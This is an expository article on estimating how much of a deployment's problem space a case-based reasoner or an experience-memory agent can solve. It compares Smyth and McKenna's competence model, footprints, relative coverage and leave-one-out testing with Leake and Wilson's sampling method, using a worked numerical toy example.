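# Measuring How Much of a Deployment Space an Agent's Past Experience Covers

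## What it means for past experience to cover future tasks

Case-based reasoning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar one in its records and adapting the old solution. Each record, or case, holds a past problem and its solution, and the program's searchable cases make up its case base. The approach grew out of Roger Schank's work on the role of reminding in human problem solving. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) identifies the first such program as CYRUS, Janet Kolodner's system at Yale, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. By the autumn of 1990, Lockheed was regularly using a case-based program in Palo Alto to help staff choose which aircraft parts to heat together in a large oven. The job had no good theory behind it, and only a few experienced people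 did it well.

The design has returned with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Many of these agents keep records of earlier runs, called an experience memory, and search them when a new task comes in. People who deploy such an agent want to know how much of its future work these records prepare it for. They usually call this coverage, but the term can refer to several different quantities.

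### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza divided case-based reasoning into four steps, and their names for the steps are still used. In the retrieve step, the program compares the new problem's description with those in its case base and picks the closest case or cases. In the reuse step, it turns the old solution into a proposal for the new problem. In plain classification, it copies the old label. In other tasks, it has to adapt the old solution, either by transforming it or by replaying the method that produced it.

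The revise step tests the proposal and repairs it if it fails. The verdict can come from a simulator, a teacher, or the real world, though real-world results are sometimes slow. A medical treatment, for example, may take months to show whether it worked, and Aamodt and Plaza say the case must be marked as not yet evaluated until then. The retain step stores whatever may help later, including failures, since a record of a failed attempt can help prevent the same mistake.

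Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, says that case-based reasoning relies on two assumptions about the world, that similar problems have similar solutions and that the types of problem a system meets tend to recur. Either can fail while the other holds. A travel agency may have excellent itineraries on file for routes that nobody books any more, or it may get a request that looks just like an old one but needs a quite different answer because an airline has changed its rules. When both assumptions hold, Leake points out, a case-based system needs to handle only the types of problem that occur in practice, while a system that reasons from general rules must allow for every problem that is possible in principle.

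### The same cycle in a language-model agent

The resemblance between these older programs and today's agents is more than a loose analogy. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, wrote down a language-model agent formally as a case-based reasoner. Their agent answers research questions by searching the web and using other tools. A case is a triple: the task, the plan, and a 1 or 0 for success or failure. In the simpler of two versions, the agent converts the text of the new task into a vector of numbers (an embedding) and retrieves the stored tasks whose vectors point in the most similar direction, a comparison that goes by the name of cosine similarity. The language model reads the retrieved cases together with the new task and writes a plan. After the run the program appends a new triple to the memory. In symbols, the agent in situation s with memory M takes action a with probability

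π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over the cases c in M. The first factor, μ, is the probability of retrieving case c, and the second is the probability that the language model chooses action a after reading c.

Zhou and colleagues expand this into the probability of a whole run and name the factors after the old steps, but they merge reuse and revision, which both happen inside the model as it writes. A separate factor covers the environment's evaluation of the result, which comes after the agent has acted. According to Leake, many successful systems of the 1990s only retrieved and proposed a case, and left a human user to adapt and evaluate it. An agent that acts by itself has no such user, so it matters more to know beforehand whether its experience fits the task.

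Other designs define a case differently. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, give a case four components (problem, solution, outcome and background data such as time and origin) and let the agent store a new case only if its estimated usefulness passes a threshold. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats case-based memory as a separate category, consisting of lightly processed records that an agent can replay or use as worked examples. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) attaches executable code to each case and filters cases for quality before storing them. Cases can also differ in size. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), which concerns agents that play games against an opponent, a unit of experience is a single move.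 The reward comes only at the end of the game, so the program has to divide the credit for a win or a loss among all the moves that led to it. Whether a stored move counts as a success therefore depends partly on how the program divides the credit.

Unlike a pure case-based reasoner, which can do nothing with an empty case base, a language model can do a great deal with an empty memory. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart disease that Phyllis Koton developed at MIT in the late 1980s, is a partial precedent because it fell back on a slow causal model of the heart whenever its cases failed to give a correct answer. For systems like these, what the system can solve is a separate quantity from what its stored experience lets it solve.

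### Problems, frequencies and solutions

Four terms are enough to state the coverage question exactly. The problem space is the set of all problems that someone could pose to the system. The deployment distribution says how often each of those problems actually arises in use. The solves relation holds between a case and a problem if the system, having retrieved that case and adapted it, produces an acceptable solution. Competence is the share of problems that the system solves, with each problem weighted by how often it arises:

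competence = Σ D(p) × solved(p).

The sum runs over every problem p in the problem space. D(p) is the frequency of p under the deployment distribution, and solved(p) is 1 if the system solves p and 0 otherwise. Where problems vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. For a pure case-based reasoner, solved(p) depends on the case the system retrieves, so even a perfect case adds nothing to competence if the search never retrieves it.

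Leake and Wilson (2011), in *How Many Cases Do You Need?*, define coverage without weights, as the fraction of problems for which retrieving and adapting a case leads to a correct solution. This treats all problems as equally likely. Yang and Zhu (2001), in *A Case-Addition Policy for Case-Base Maintenance*, weight problems by frequency, using travel planning as an example. If more people want to go from one particular city to another, a stored plan for that route is more useful than a plan for an obscure one. They then set all the frequencies equal to simplify the rest of their discussion. This is reasonable for their purpose of choosing a small case base out of a large one, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a system is fit for a given job.

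The solves relation is easier to check in some domains than in others. Yang and Zhu tested their method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. With four disks there are 81 possible positions, and each pair of a starting position and a goal is a problem, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 problems. They counted a stored plan as covering another problem if turning the plan into a solution took at most two added steps, a limit they chose. A computer can check that for every pair of cases. This isn't possible for an agent that writes research reports, because someone has to judge each report, judges disagree, and the same model given the same case may succeed on one run and fail on the next. In that setting, solved(p) is better read as a probability of success, and the formula for competence stays the same.

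The best-known competence models use sets built by applying the solves relation to each case. *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* defines a case's coverage set as the problems it can solve. No one can list all future problems, so the paper estimates this set by using the stored cases in their place.

### A case base on a line

We can compare measures on the same toy example, in which every problem is a number from 0 to 10. The case base holds six cases, at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 5.0 and 8.0, and each case solves any problem within 0.5 of it. Retrieval always returns the nearest case, and the system has no language model to solve problems that the cases can't, so it solves a problem exactly when some case can.

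The four cases on the left overlap heavily and together solve every problem from 0.5 to 2.1, a stretch of length 1.6. The case at 5.0 solves 4.5 to 5.5 and the case at 8.0 solves 7.5 to 8.5, so each adds 1.0. The covered stretches total 3.6 out of 10. If every problem in the range is equally likely, the true coverage of this case base, and its competence, is 36%.

Three questions that are easy to confuse have different answers here. The first is whether a problem is familiar, meaning that it resembles what the system has seen. By a simple count of neighbours, the problem 2.2 is familiar, because four of the six cases lie within 1.5 of it. The problem 8.4 has only one case within that distance. Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs often do something similar, estimating how densely the known data lie around a new point.

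The stored experience solves the less familiar of these two problems but not the more familiar one. The nearest case to 2.2 is 0.6 away, which is just too far, so the system fails. The nearest case to 8.4 is 0.4 away, and the system succeeds. Familiarity is evidence of success only to the extent that Leake's first assumption holds at the distances involved, and a count of neighbours doesn't measure how far a solution can be from a new problem and still work.

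A score for a single problem, however good, cannot determine what share of deployment problems the system would solve, because that share also depends on which problems turn up. An engineer needs the share to decide whether to deploy the agent at all, whereas deciding whether to let it act on a particular task requires knowing whether it can solve that task.

In selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs that the model answers. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) uses the word this way and pairs it with risk, the average loss on the answered inputs. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) also uses it this way and gives "participation" as a synonym. "Acceptance rate" is a clearer name, because the quantity does not measure whether the answers are right.

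The two senses of coverage can give very different figures, as the toy case base shows. Suppose the system acts on any problem within 1.0 of a stored case and otherwise abstains. It then acts on everything from 0 to 2.6, from 4 to 6 and from 7 to 9, a total length of 6.6. If all problems are equally likely, its acceptance rate, which a machine-learning paper would report as coverage, is 66%. It still solves only 36% of all problems, so its answers are wrong on about 45% of the problems it acts on. Loosening the threshold until the system acts on everything would raise coverage in the machine-learning sense to 100% without increasing the number of problems solved.

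### One case base, many coverage figures

The same six cases give different coverage when the deployment changes. If 90% of problems fall uniformly between 1 and 2 and the other 10% are uniform over the whole range, the system solves all of the first group and 36% of the second, so its coverage is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.936, or about 94%. If the 90% fall between 6 and 7 instead, where the system solves nothing, coverage is less than 4%. The experience, the retrieval method and the solves relation are identical in all three deployments, so this case base has no single coverage figure without a stated deployment distribution.

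Engineers who study the reliability of ordinary software reached the same conclusion. They call the deployment distribution an operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over demands, each weighted by its frequency in use. When each task either succeeds or fails, this probability is one minus competence. Two people who run the same program can therefore see different failure rates. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused trouble, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The effect of a gap in a case base also depends on how often problems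 fall in it. The uncovered part of the line is 6.4 units long in every version of the example, but it contains 64% of problems under the uniform deployment and only 6.4% when most problems fall between 1 and 2.

The effect also appears with real models, though older ones. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested several models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions: BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, and RACE-H, which has high-school-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, so its weighted accuracy falls from about 87% when one question in ten comes from RACE-H to about 59% when nine in ten do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, and the same change of mix lowers its weighted accuracy only from about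 89% to 85%. The deployment distribution therefore matters more when a system's performance is more uneven. A system that relies on stored cases is likely to be very uneven, because it handles tasks similar to its records well and other tasks poorly.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose those mixes for illustration without measuring how people use the models, and they say that finding realistic profiles is a separate problem. That problem is hard for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes an agent's operational profile as open-ended, because the agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that no designer listed. Leake and Wilson had similarly said that the problems a case-based reasoner will face may be impossible to know in advance.

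Even inexact knowledge of the deployment is better than none. When precise frequencies would be hard to defend, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. If an assessor of the toy system knows only that between 0% and 90% of the traffic is concentrated between 1 and 2, with the rest spread evenly over the line, coverage could be anywhere from 36% to 94%. The assessor can narrow this range by learning more about the traffic, but not by studying the six cases more closely.

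## Smyth's competence model: which problems each stored case can solve

The best-known model of what a case base can solve began as a method for deciding which cases to throw away. A case-based reasoner that keeps every case it learns becomes slower, because each retrieval has more records to search, and eventually the search costs more than the extra cases are worth. Researchers in the early 1990s called this the swamping problem. Machine learning already had a remedy for similar trouble in other programs, which was to delete stored knowledge that didn't pay its way. Minton's utility metric, from 1990, scores each stored item as

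utility = (how often the program applies it × average saving) − cost of matching it,

and the program deletes any item with a negative score.

In 1995 Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, pointed out that deleting low-utility knowledge is safe only for a program that has another way to solve problems. Minton's system, Prodigy/EBL, could always work a problem out from first principles. Its stored knowledge only saved time, so a bad deletion slowed it down without reducing the range of problems it could solve. A pure case-based reasoner has no such fallback. If it deletes the only case that could solve some class of problems, it permanently loses the ability to solve them, however long it searches. The utility metric doesn't prevent this, since a case can have a low score precisely because it solves an unusual problem that no other case can.

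To delete cases safely, the program needs information about which problems each case can solve and which other cases could solve them instead. Smyth and Keane based their model on these two kinds of information.

### Stored cases as stand-ins for future problems

Write T for the problem space and C for the case base. The coverage set of a case and the reachability set of a problem are then

Coverage(c) = {t in T : c solves t}

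Reachability(t) = {c in C : c solves t}.

A case's coverage set (the problems it can solve) and a problem's reachability set (the cases that can solve it) come from the same table. If each row is a case and each column is a problem, the rows give the coverage sets and the columns give the reachability sets. One case may solve another case's problem even when the reverse isn't true. For example, a planner that can drop a step from an old plan but can't invent a new one can adapt a long plan into a short one, but not a short plan into a long one.

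Since nobody can fill in this table for every problem in T, Smyth and Keane let the stored cases stand in for the future ones. Every case contains a problem, so a program can test which stored problems each case would solve, and both sets become finite:

Coverage(c) = {c′ in C : c solves c′}

Reachability(c) = {c′ in C : c′ solves c}.

Barry Smyth and Elizabeth McKenna later named this step the representativeness assumption in *Building Compact Competent Case-Bases* (in Althoff, Bergmann and Branting, eds., *Case-Based Reasoning Research and Development*, 1999). The assumption is that the stored cases are a fair sample of future problems.

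They expected the objection that this amounts to assuming the system has already solved every problem it will face. They reply first that a new problem doesn't have to be in the case base, only close enough to a stored one for the system to adapt the old solution. Their second reply is that everyone who builds a case-based reasoner makes the same assumption without stating it, because a case base unlike the future problems would be unsuitable for solving them. They add that all inductive learning also depends on representative examples. This second reply explains why a builder should want a representative case base, but it gives no reason to think that any particular case base is representative.

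Smyth and Keane had made the more guarded claim that many domains, not all, are suitable, and they wrote that the model becomes unreliable when the cases are a poor guide to the distribution of future problems. In the lecture slides *Case-Based Reasoning 6*, Watson writes that the model's predictions will get worse where its assumptions fail, and adds "gracefully?"

### Four kinds of case, and an order for deleting them

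Smyth and Keane used the two sets to classify cases by the effect of deleting them. A pivotal case is one that no other case can solve, so its reachability set contains only itself. Deleting it leaves the system unable to solve at least that problem. A case is auxiliary if some other case solves it, everything it solves, and more, so deleting it only slows the system down.

Support cases and spanning cases lie in between. Support cases come in groups with the same coverage set. Any one member can solve every problem the group covers, but losing the last member is as bad as losing a pivotal case. A spanning case links regions that other cases cover independently. Suppose case 1 solves the problem of case 2, and case 2 solves the problem of case 3. Case 2 is expendable as long as the other two remain, since case 1 can solve case 2's problem and case 3 can solve its own. If case 3 is removed,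 only case 2 can solve case 3's problem.

Footprint deletion removes cases by category, starting with auxiliary cases, then support cases (largest group first), then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when no others are left. Within a category, it can delete the case that the most other cases can solve, or the one with the smallest coverage set. Smyth and Keane also tried a hybrid that uses Minton's utility score to choose within a category, so speed decides between cases in the same competence category.

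Smyth and Keane tested the policies on a small program that valued houses by looking up the most similar property on file. With learning switched off, its 50 starting cases solved all 160 target problems. They then ran the problems again and let the program store new cases up to a limit of 75, which it reached after 25 problems. From then on it had to delete a case before it could add one. Competence stayed at 100% under footprint deletion and under the hybrid, but fell to 86% under random deletion and 80% under utility deletion. Minton's metric did worse than random deletion, which fits the diagnosis that it works against rare but indispensable cases.

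The 50 cases consisted of 20 pivotal, 25 support, 5 auxiliary and no spanning cases, and the support cases formed seven groups. Under the model, 27 cases should therefore be enough for full competence, namely all the pivotal cases and one from each support group. Smyth and Keane checked this by repeating the experiment with limits from 5 to 95 cases. When the limit was just over 25, both footprint policies reached about 90% of full competence, while the other two policies reached about 60%. The footprint result is close to the prediction, though it isn't a precise test of it.

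The first experiment was also a fairly easy test, because the initial cases could already solve every target problem and the policy had to protect about 27 of those cases in a store with room for 75. It shows that the categories identify the right cases to keep when the case base can already solve every problem it will face, but not how much of a wider range of problems the case base would solve.

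Zhu and Yang (1999), in *Remembering to Add*, proposed a policy that adds cases instead of deleting them. They proved that the resulting case base's coverage is always within a fixed bound of the best possible coverage, and found that it is often much closer. This guarantee is relative to the best case base that the available cases allow, so a case base can meet it and still solve few of the problems that come up in use.

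### Competence groups and the density formula

The four categories are coarse, because a pivotal case that solves one stored problem is classified the same way as one that solves fifty. From 1998, Smyth and McKenna worked on a quantitative model, and they began by dividing the case base into regions.

The related set of a case is the union of its coverage set and its reachability set, so it contains every case that it solves or that solves it. Two cases share coverage if their related sets overlap. A competence group is a maximal set of cases connected by such overlaps, so no case in one group shares coverage with a case in another. Two members of a group may not be able to solve each other, because they may be connected only through a chain of other cases.

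The case base on the line has three groups. The cases at 1.0 and 1.6 are 0.6 apart, too far to solve each other, but both have 1.2 and 1.4 in their related sets, so the four cases on the left form one group. The cases at 5.0 and 8.0 each form a group of their own. (To work out these sets one has to imagine the system retrieving some other case than the problem's own. With strict nearest-neighbour retrieval, a stored problem would always bring back itself.)

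Since the groups don't interact, Smyth and McKenna could estimate the coverage of each one separately and add up the results. Their first estimate used density. Cases packed closely together duplicate one another's work, so a dense group should cover less than a loose group of the same size. Leake and Wilson write the formula out. The density of a case within group G is its average similarity to the other members, the density of the group is the average over its members, and

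group coverage = 1 + |G| × (1 − group density),

where |G| is the number of cases in the group. A group of identical cases has a density of 1 and a coverage of 1, the same as a single case, however many copies it contains. As the members become less alike, the figure rises towards one unit per case plus one.

On the line, the average distance between members of the left-hand group is one third. If similarity is 1 minus a tenth of the distance, so that it reaches zero only across the whole range, the group's density is 0.967 and its coverage is 1.13. If similarity is 1 minus the distance, so that it reaches zero at a distance of 1, density is 0.667 and coverage is 2.33. The four cases together actually solve a stretch 1.6 times as long as a single case does, so the first estimate is too low and the second too high. The estimate depends on how steeply similarity falls with distance. Designers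 normally choose that slope for retrieval, where it makes no difference because both versions rank the cases near a problem in the same order.

Watson also lists the condition that the problem space be regular and uniform, meaning that similar problems have similar solutions to the same degree everywhere. Where a small change in the problem changes the solution a lot, two cases can be very similar and still not redundant. For example, similar houses on either side of a school-district boundary may have very different prices.

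*An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* reports that the 1998 model predicted true competence accurately under a variety of conditions, but it gives no figures with the claim. This is hard to assess without knowing how large the errors were, or whether "accurately" means that the estimates matched the true percentages or only rose and fell with them. The second meaning seems more likely, since the formula's output is a number of cases. Leake and Wilson, who later compared the model's estimates with measured accuracy, note that the formula was never meant to yield a percentage.

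### Relative coverage and the footprint

In 1999 Smyth and McKenna introduced a finer measure, which scores single cases instead of groups and needs no similarity scale. It rests on the observation that a case deserves less credit for solving a problem if many other cases can solve it too:

RelativeCoverage(c) = Σ 1 / |Reachability(c′)|,

where the sum runs over every case c′ in the coverage set of c. In effect, each stored problem has one unit of credit, which it splits equally among the cases that can solve it.

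*Building Compact Competent Case-Bases* gives an example of relative coverage with four cases. Case A solves only itself, and no other case solves it, so it scores 1. Case B solves itself, C and D. It is the only case that solves B, one of two that solve C and one of three that solve D, so it scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6. Case C solves itself and D, so it scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. Case D solves only itself and scores 1/3. The older scheme classed both A and B as pivotal without distinguishing between them, but relative coverage ranks B well above A.

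The same arithmetic for the six cases on the line gives these values:

| Case | Stored cases it solves | Category | Relative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | auxiliary | 5/6 |
| 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | support | 7/6 |
| 1.4 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | support | 7/6 |
| 1.6 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | auxiliary | 5/6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | pivotal | 1 |
| 8.0 | 8.0 | pivotal | 1 |

The case at 1.2 gets 1/3 from each of the problems at 1.0 and 1.6, which three cases can solve, and 1/4 from each of the problems at 1.2 and 1.4, which four cases can solve, for a total of 7/6.

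The next step is to find a small set of cases that can solve the same problems as the full set, which Smyth and McKenna call the footprint. In *Footprint-Based Retrieval* (Smyth and McKenna, 1999), the program sorts the cases in each group from highest to lowest relative coverage and goes down the list. It keeps a case only if those already kept can't solve it, and it repeats the pass until nothing changes. A version from 2000 picks the case with the largest coverage set, removes every case that it solves, updates the remaining sets and starts again. Both procedures are greedy, so they find a small footprint quickly but don't guarantee the smallest one.

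On the line, either procedure keeps the cases at 1.2, 5.0 and 8.0. The case at 1.4 ties with the one at 1.2, so the program could have kept it instead. Once the program has kept either of them, it doesn't need the other three cases on the left.

*An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model* calculates the competence of the whole case base by adding up the relative coverage of the footprint cases in each group, then adding the group totals. For the six cases, the result is 7/6 + 1 + 1, or about 3.17.

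The model has to be updated whenever a case is added, which matters for an agent that stores a case after every run. In the basic procedure, the program compares each new case with every stored one to find which cases it solves and which solve it. A new case can also fall between two groups and join them into one. The same paper proposes a shortcut that compares the new case with the footprint first, and then only with the related sets of the nearest footprint cases. On a case base of 1,400 package holidays, this took about a fifth of the comparisons, and the reduction grew with the case base.

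All of these sets are defined on the assumption that a single case solves each problem. In *Competence Guided Model for Casebase Maintenance*, Mathew and Chakraborti (2017) studied systems that combine several cases into one solution, for which the footprint can be wrong. If a problem needs two cases together, it belongs to neither case's coverage set, so neither case gets credit for helping to solve it. They proposed the retention score as an alternative measure and reported that it overcame this limitation on synthetic data and in a tutoring application. The same limitation applies to language-model agents that read several retrieved records before writing a plan.

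### What a footprint keeps and what it loses

Smyth and McKenna describe the footprint as providing the same coverage as the whole case base. It does cover the same stored cases, but it may cover fewer of the problems they stand for. On the line, the full case base solves a total length of 3.6. The footprint solves 0.7 to 1.7, 4.5 to 5.5 and 7.5 to 8.5, a total of 3.0. It loses the problems from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 1.7 to 2.1, so with a uniform deployment true coverage drops from 36% to 30%. The case at 1.6 counted as auxiliary because 1.2 solves every stored case that 1.6 solves. But 1.6 also solved the problems from 1.7 to 2.1, which didn't count because no stored case lay there.

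Smyth and McKenna found the same loss with real data. They drew case bases at random from a set of 500 records of residential property in Boston and tested them on 200 problems that the case base didn't contain. With 300 cases, a search of the full case base solved 86% of the problems, while a search of the footprint alone solved 77%, so the cases outside the footprint were helping to solve problems that the model didn't represent. Smyth and McKenna then used the footprint only as an index. The program finds the footprint case nearest to the new problem, then searches that case's related set for something closer. This solved 84.5% of the problems. In the travel domain, with 1,000 cases, the two-stage search looked at about 14% of the case base and still found the nearest case 96% of the time.

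A related experiment in *Building Compact Competent Case-Bases* allows a more direct comparison between coverage of stored cases and coverage of new problems. Smyth and McKenna took four data sets, set aside 100 random problems from each, and sorted the remaining cases by relative coverage. They then applied the condensed nearest neighbour method, an editing procedure from the 1960s, to the sorted cases. It keeps a case only if the cases already kept can't solve it, and stops when the kept cases solve the entire training set. They repeated this 100 times for each data set, with these average results:

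| Data set | Cases kept | Training cases solved | Unseen problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 49 of 251 | 100% | 85.3% |
| Credit | 299 of 590 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Travel | 165 of 600 | 100% | 86.4% |
| Property | 45 of 406 | 100% | 94.6% |

The unseen problems were drawn at random from the same data sets, so the representativeness assumption held about as well as it ever can. Even so, case bases that solved all their training cases failed on 5% to 40% of new problems, and the 100% in the third column does not indicate which data set would do badly.

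Relative coverage ranked cases better than the unsorted method did. When Smyth and McKenna trimmed or extended the case bases to the same size, those built with relative coverage solved between one and two percentage points more unseen problems on all four data sets. The advantage was larger when only the first few cases had been added. In the travel domain, a tenth of the cases chosen by relative coverage could solve about 65% of the training set, against 40% for the unsorted method. Choosing cases in this order therefore helps a good deal when there is room for only a small case base.

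For the travel and property systems in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, a problem counts as solved if its similarity to the retrieved case exceeds a threshold. No customer judged whether the holiday was a good match. The model and the test therefore both measure similarity, so agreement between them is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a domain where a very similar case can still fail to solve the problem.

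Pruning also undermines the assumption the model rests on. Before deletion, four of the six cases on the line lie between 1 and 2. If those cases came from real traffic, they suggest, though from a very small sample, that most problems fall in that range. Only one of the footprint's three cases lies there, so the footprint no longer shows this concentration. Anyone who wants to use the case base as a sample of the deployment has to do so before editing it, or keep a separate count of incoming problems.

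### Competence holes

The model can also help people decide which cases to add. Watson defines a competence hole as any uncovered region of the problem space, and says that how interesting a hole is depends on its size and its relevance to users' problems. Some holes exist because the case base lacks cases, and these reduce the system's coverage. Others exist because the domain rules out certain combinations of features, such as a cruise to a landlocked city. The system doesn't need to solve those problems because no one will ever pose them.

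The two types of hole look identical from the cases alone, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the domain. On the line, the largest hole runs from 2.1 to 4.5. If problems in that stretch are impossible, the real problem space is 7.6 units long instead of 10, and with uniform deployment the same six cases cover 47% of it instead of 36%.

Watson's slides describe how to find holes that are likely to be worth filling. For each pair of competence groups, the program finds the two most similar cases, one from each group, called the boundary pair. It then proposes a new case between each group and its nearest neighbour, built from the related sets of their boundary pair. The new case takes the mean of each numerical feature and the most frequent value of each categorical feature. The idea is that nearby groups may eventually merge, and that the cases missing between them would be especially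 valuable.

The method proposes a case at 6.5, between the groups at 5.0 and 8.0. Once someone supplies a solution for it, the system can solve every problem from 6 to 7. If deployment problems are spread evenly, coverage rises from 36% to 46%. If 90% of them fall between 6 and 7, coverage rises from under 4% to about 95%. If 90% fall between 1 and 2, it rises by one percentage point. The method proposes the same case in all three deployments because it doesn't use information about how often each problem occurs.

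The method does less well on the other side. The related set of the case at 1.6 contains three cases close together, while that of the case at 5.0 contains only one. If the program pools the two sets, their mean is 2.3, near the edge of a region the system already covers. The method also looks only between groups, so it misses the uncovered stretches at the two ends of the line, from 0 to 0.5 and from 8.5 to 10, which make up almost a third of everything the system can't solve.

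### A case base always covers all of itself

Every stored case solves its own problem, so the coverage sets of a case base together include every case in it. If stored cases stand in for future problems, the calculated share of problems that the system can solve is always 100%, whether the case base holds one case or a thousand.

Relative coverage needs to count each case as covering itself in order to protect isolated cases. Dropping self-coverage is an obvious repair, but it would upset the ranking. On the line, 1.2 would then score 4/3 and 1.0 would score 2/3, while 5.0 and 8.0 would both score zero, even though losing either would harm the system more than losing any case on the left. Slides by Mathew and Chakraborti (2016) contain a small, similar example in which a case's coverage set lists only other cases.

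The summed score doesn't give the percentage of the deployment space covered either. Across a whole case base, relative coverage always adds up to the number of cases, because each stored problem contributes exactly one unit. The footprint's 3.17 out of 6 therefore reflects how much the stored cases duplicate one another. If the problem space ran from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 10, the coverage sets, groups, footprint and total of 3.17 would all stay the same, but with uniform deployment true coverage would fall from 36% to 0.36%.

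Turning the score into a share of deployment requires knowing how much of the problem space a typical case solves and how often problems arise in that part of the space. Smyth and McKenna obtained the percentages in their experiments by testing on problems they had kept out of the case base. A system with few cases can't set aside many for testing, which is one reason Leake and Wilson generated test problems at random.

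## Leake and Wilson's sampling test: how much of the problem space is covered

Most competence models help a builder choose among existing cases. Leake and Wilson wanted to help with the earlier decision of whether to collect more. Each new case requires an expert's time or another experiment, so the builder would first like to know how many problems the present cases can solve, how much one more case would add, and how many more it would take before further cases stopped helping. If that last number is very large, it may be better to improve the adaptation step or to give up on case-based reasoning for the job.

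The representativeness assumption is weakest this early. Cases gathered over years of use may be a fair sample of future problems, but the first thirty might not be. Leake and Wilson therefore compared estimates that use the stored cases as test problems with one that uses generated problems.

### Testing a case base on its own cases

In leave-one-out testing, the program removes each case in turn, tries to solve its problem with the remaining cases, then puts the case back. The estimated coverage is the share of problems solved. Since each case is absent when its own problem is tested, the result isn't automatically 100%.

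For the six cases on the line, the result is 4 out of 6, or 67%. Each of the four cases on the left has a neighbour 0.2 away that solves its problem. The cases at 5.0 and 8.0 have no neighbour within 0.5, so their tests fail. If all problems between 0 and 10 are equally likely, the true coverage is 36%.

Watson recommends leave-one-out testing for finding outlying cases and dense areas, which is close to what it measures here. The two failures are the pivotal cases. A pivotal case always fails the test, however useful it is, because no other stored case can solve it. Smyth and Keane's house-valuation program had 20 pivotal cases among its 50, so it could have scored at most 60% on this test, yet it solved all of its target problems.

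A case base with little redundancy therefore gets a low leave-one-out score. If we prune the toy case base to its footprint of 1.2, 5.0 and 8.0, the score drops to zero, although the system still solves 30% of the line. Adding ten cases at 1.3 to the original case base would raise the score to 14 out of 16, or 88%, without making any new problem solvable.

Leake and Wilson ran two versions of leave-one-out testing. The full version tests every stored case, while the limited version tests at most as many cases as their sampling method has test points. They also computed Smyth and McKenna's density-based group coverage.

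### Drawing problems at random

Their own proposal was a Monte Carlo method, meaning one that estimates a quantity by random sampling. The general algorithm has three steps:

1. Generate a set of problems with the desired distribution.
2. Set the total cost to zero.
3. For each problem, find the nearest case. If that case does not cover the problem, add the cost of leaving it uncovered.

In their experiments, Leake and Wilson drew problems uniformly from the whole problem space, scored each uncovered problem as 1, and divided the total by the number of problems drawn. As printed, this formula gives the share of problems that are uncovered, so coverage is one minus the result.

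The program only needs a way to test whether a case would cover a sampled problem, and Leake and Wilson used a similarity threshold. It doesn't have to solve the problem or know the correct answer, so the number of test problems is limited only by computing time, whereas leave-one-out can't run more tests than there are cases.

With 50 random points on the line, the estimate will be 36% on average, with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. One run might give 30% and the next 42%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point requires about 2,300 random points, which takes little computation if each test is only a distance calculation.

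A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a badly chosen threshold. The calculation gives 36% because we assumed that a case works up to a distance of 0.5. A threshold of 1.0 would give 66% for the same system. Leake and Wilson list the automatic choice of thresholds as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a builder needs to test on real problems how far from a case its solution still works, so the method depends more on known answers than it first appears.

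### Which future problems each estimate assumes

Leave-one-out presupposes that future problems will come from the same source as the stored cases, in the same proportions. Uniform sampling presupposes that every problem in the space is equally likely. The six cases give these expected figures for the three deployments considered earlier:

| Deployment | True coverage | Leave-one-out | Uniform sampling |
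|---|---|---|---|
| All problems equally likely | 36% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% of problems between 1 and 2 | 94% | 67% | 36% |
| 90% of problems between 6 and 7 | 4% | 67% | 36% |

Neither estimate changes with the deployment, because neither uses information about it. Uniform sampling is right in the first row only because its assumption happens to be true there. In the second row, leave-one-out comes closer because the stored cases, like the deployment's problems, are concentrated between 1 and 2.

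Coverage under a uniform distribution depends on how the builder describes the problems, so the distribution isn't a neutral choice even when nobody knows what problems will come. Suppose the number on the line is the side length of a square plot of land, and the builder records the plot's area instead. The areas run from 0 to 100, and the same six cases cover 0.25 to 4.41, 20.25 to 30.25 and 56.25 to 72.25. They now cover 30% of the range instead of 36%, although the plots and the solutions are the same.

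Uniform sampling can also produce problems that will never arise. In *Predicting Dubiosity in CBR Systems*, Mülâyim and Arcos (2010) used a data set of 100 animals, each described by 15 yes-or-no features and its number of legs. Setting the yes-or-no features at random would give a quarter of the generated animals both hair and feathers. Mülâyim and Arcos had to write constraints to exclude such animals. Without those constraints, a sampling test would count the impossible animals as gaps in coverage.

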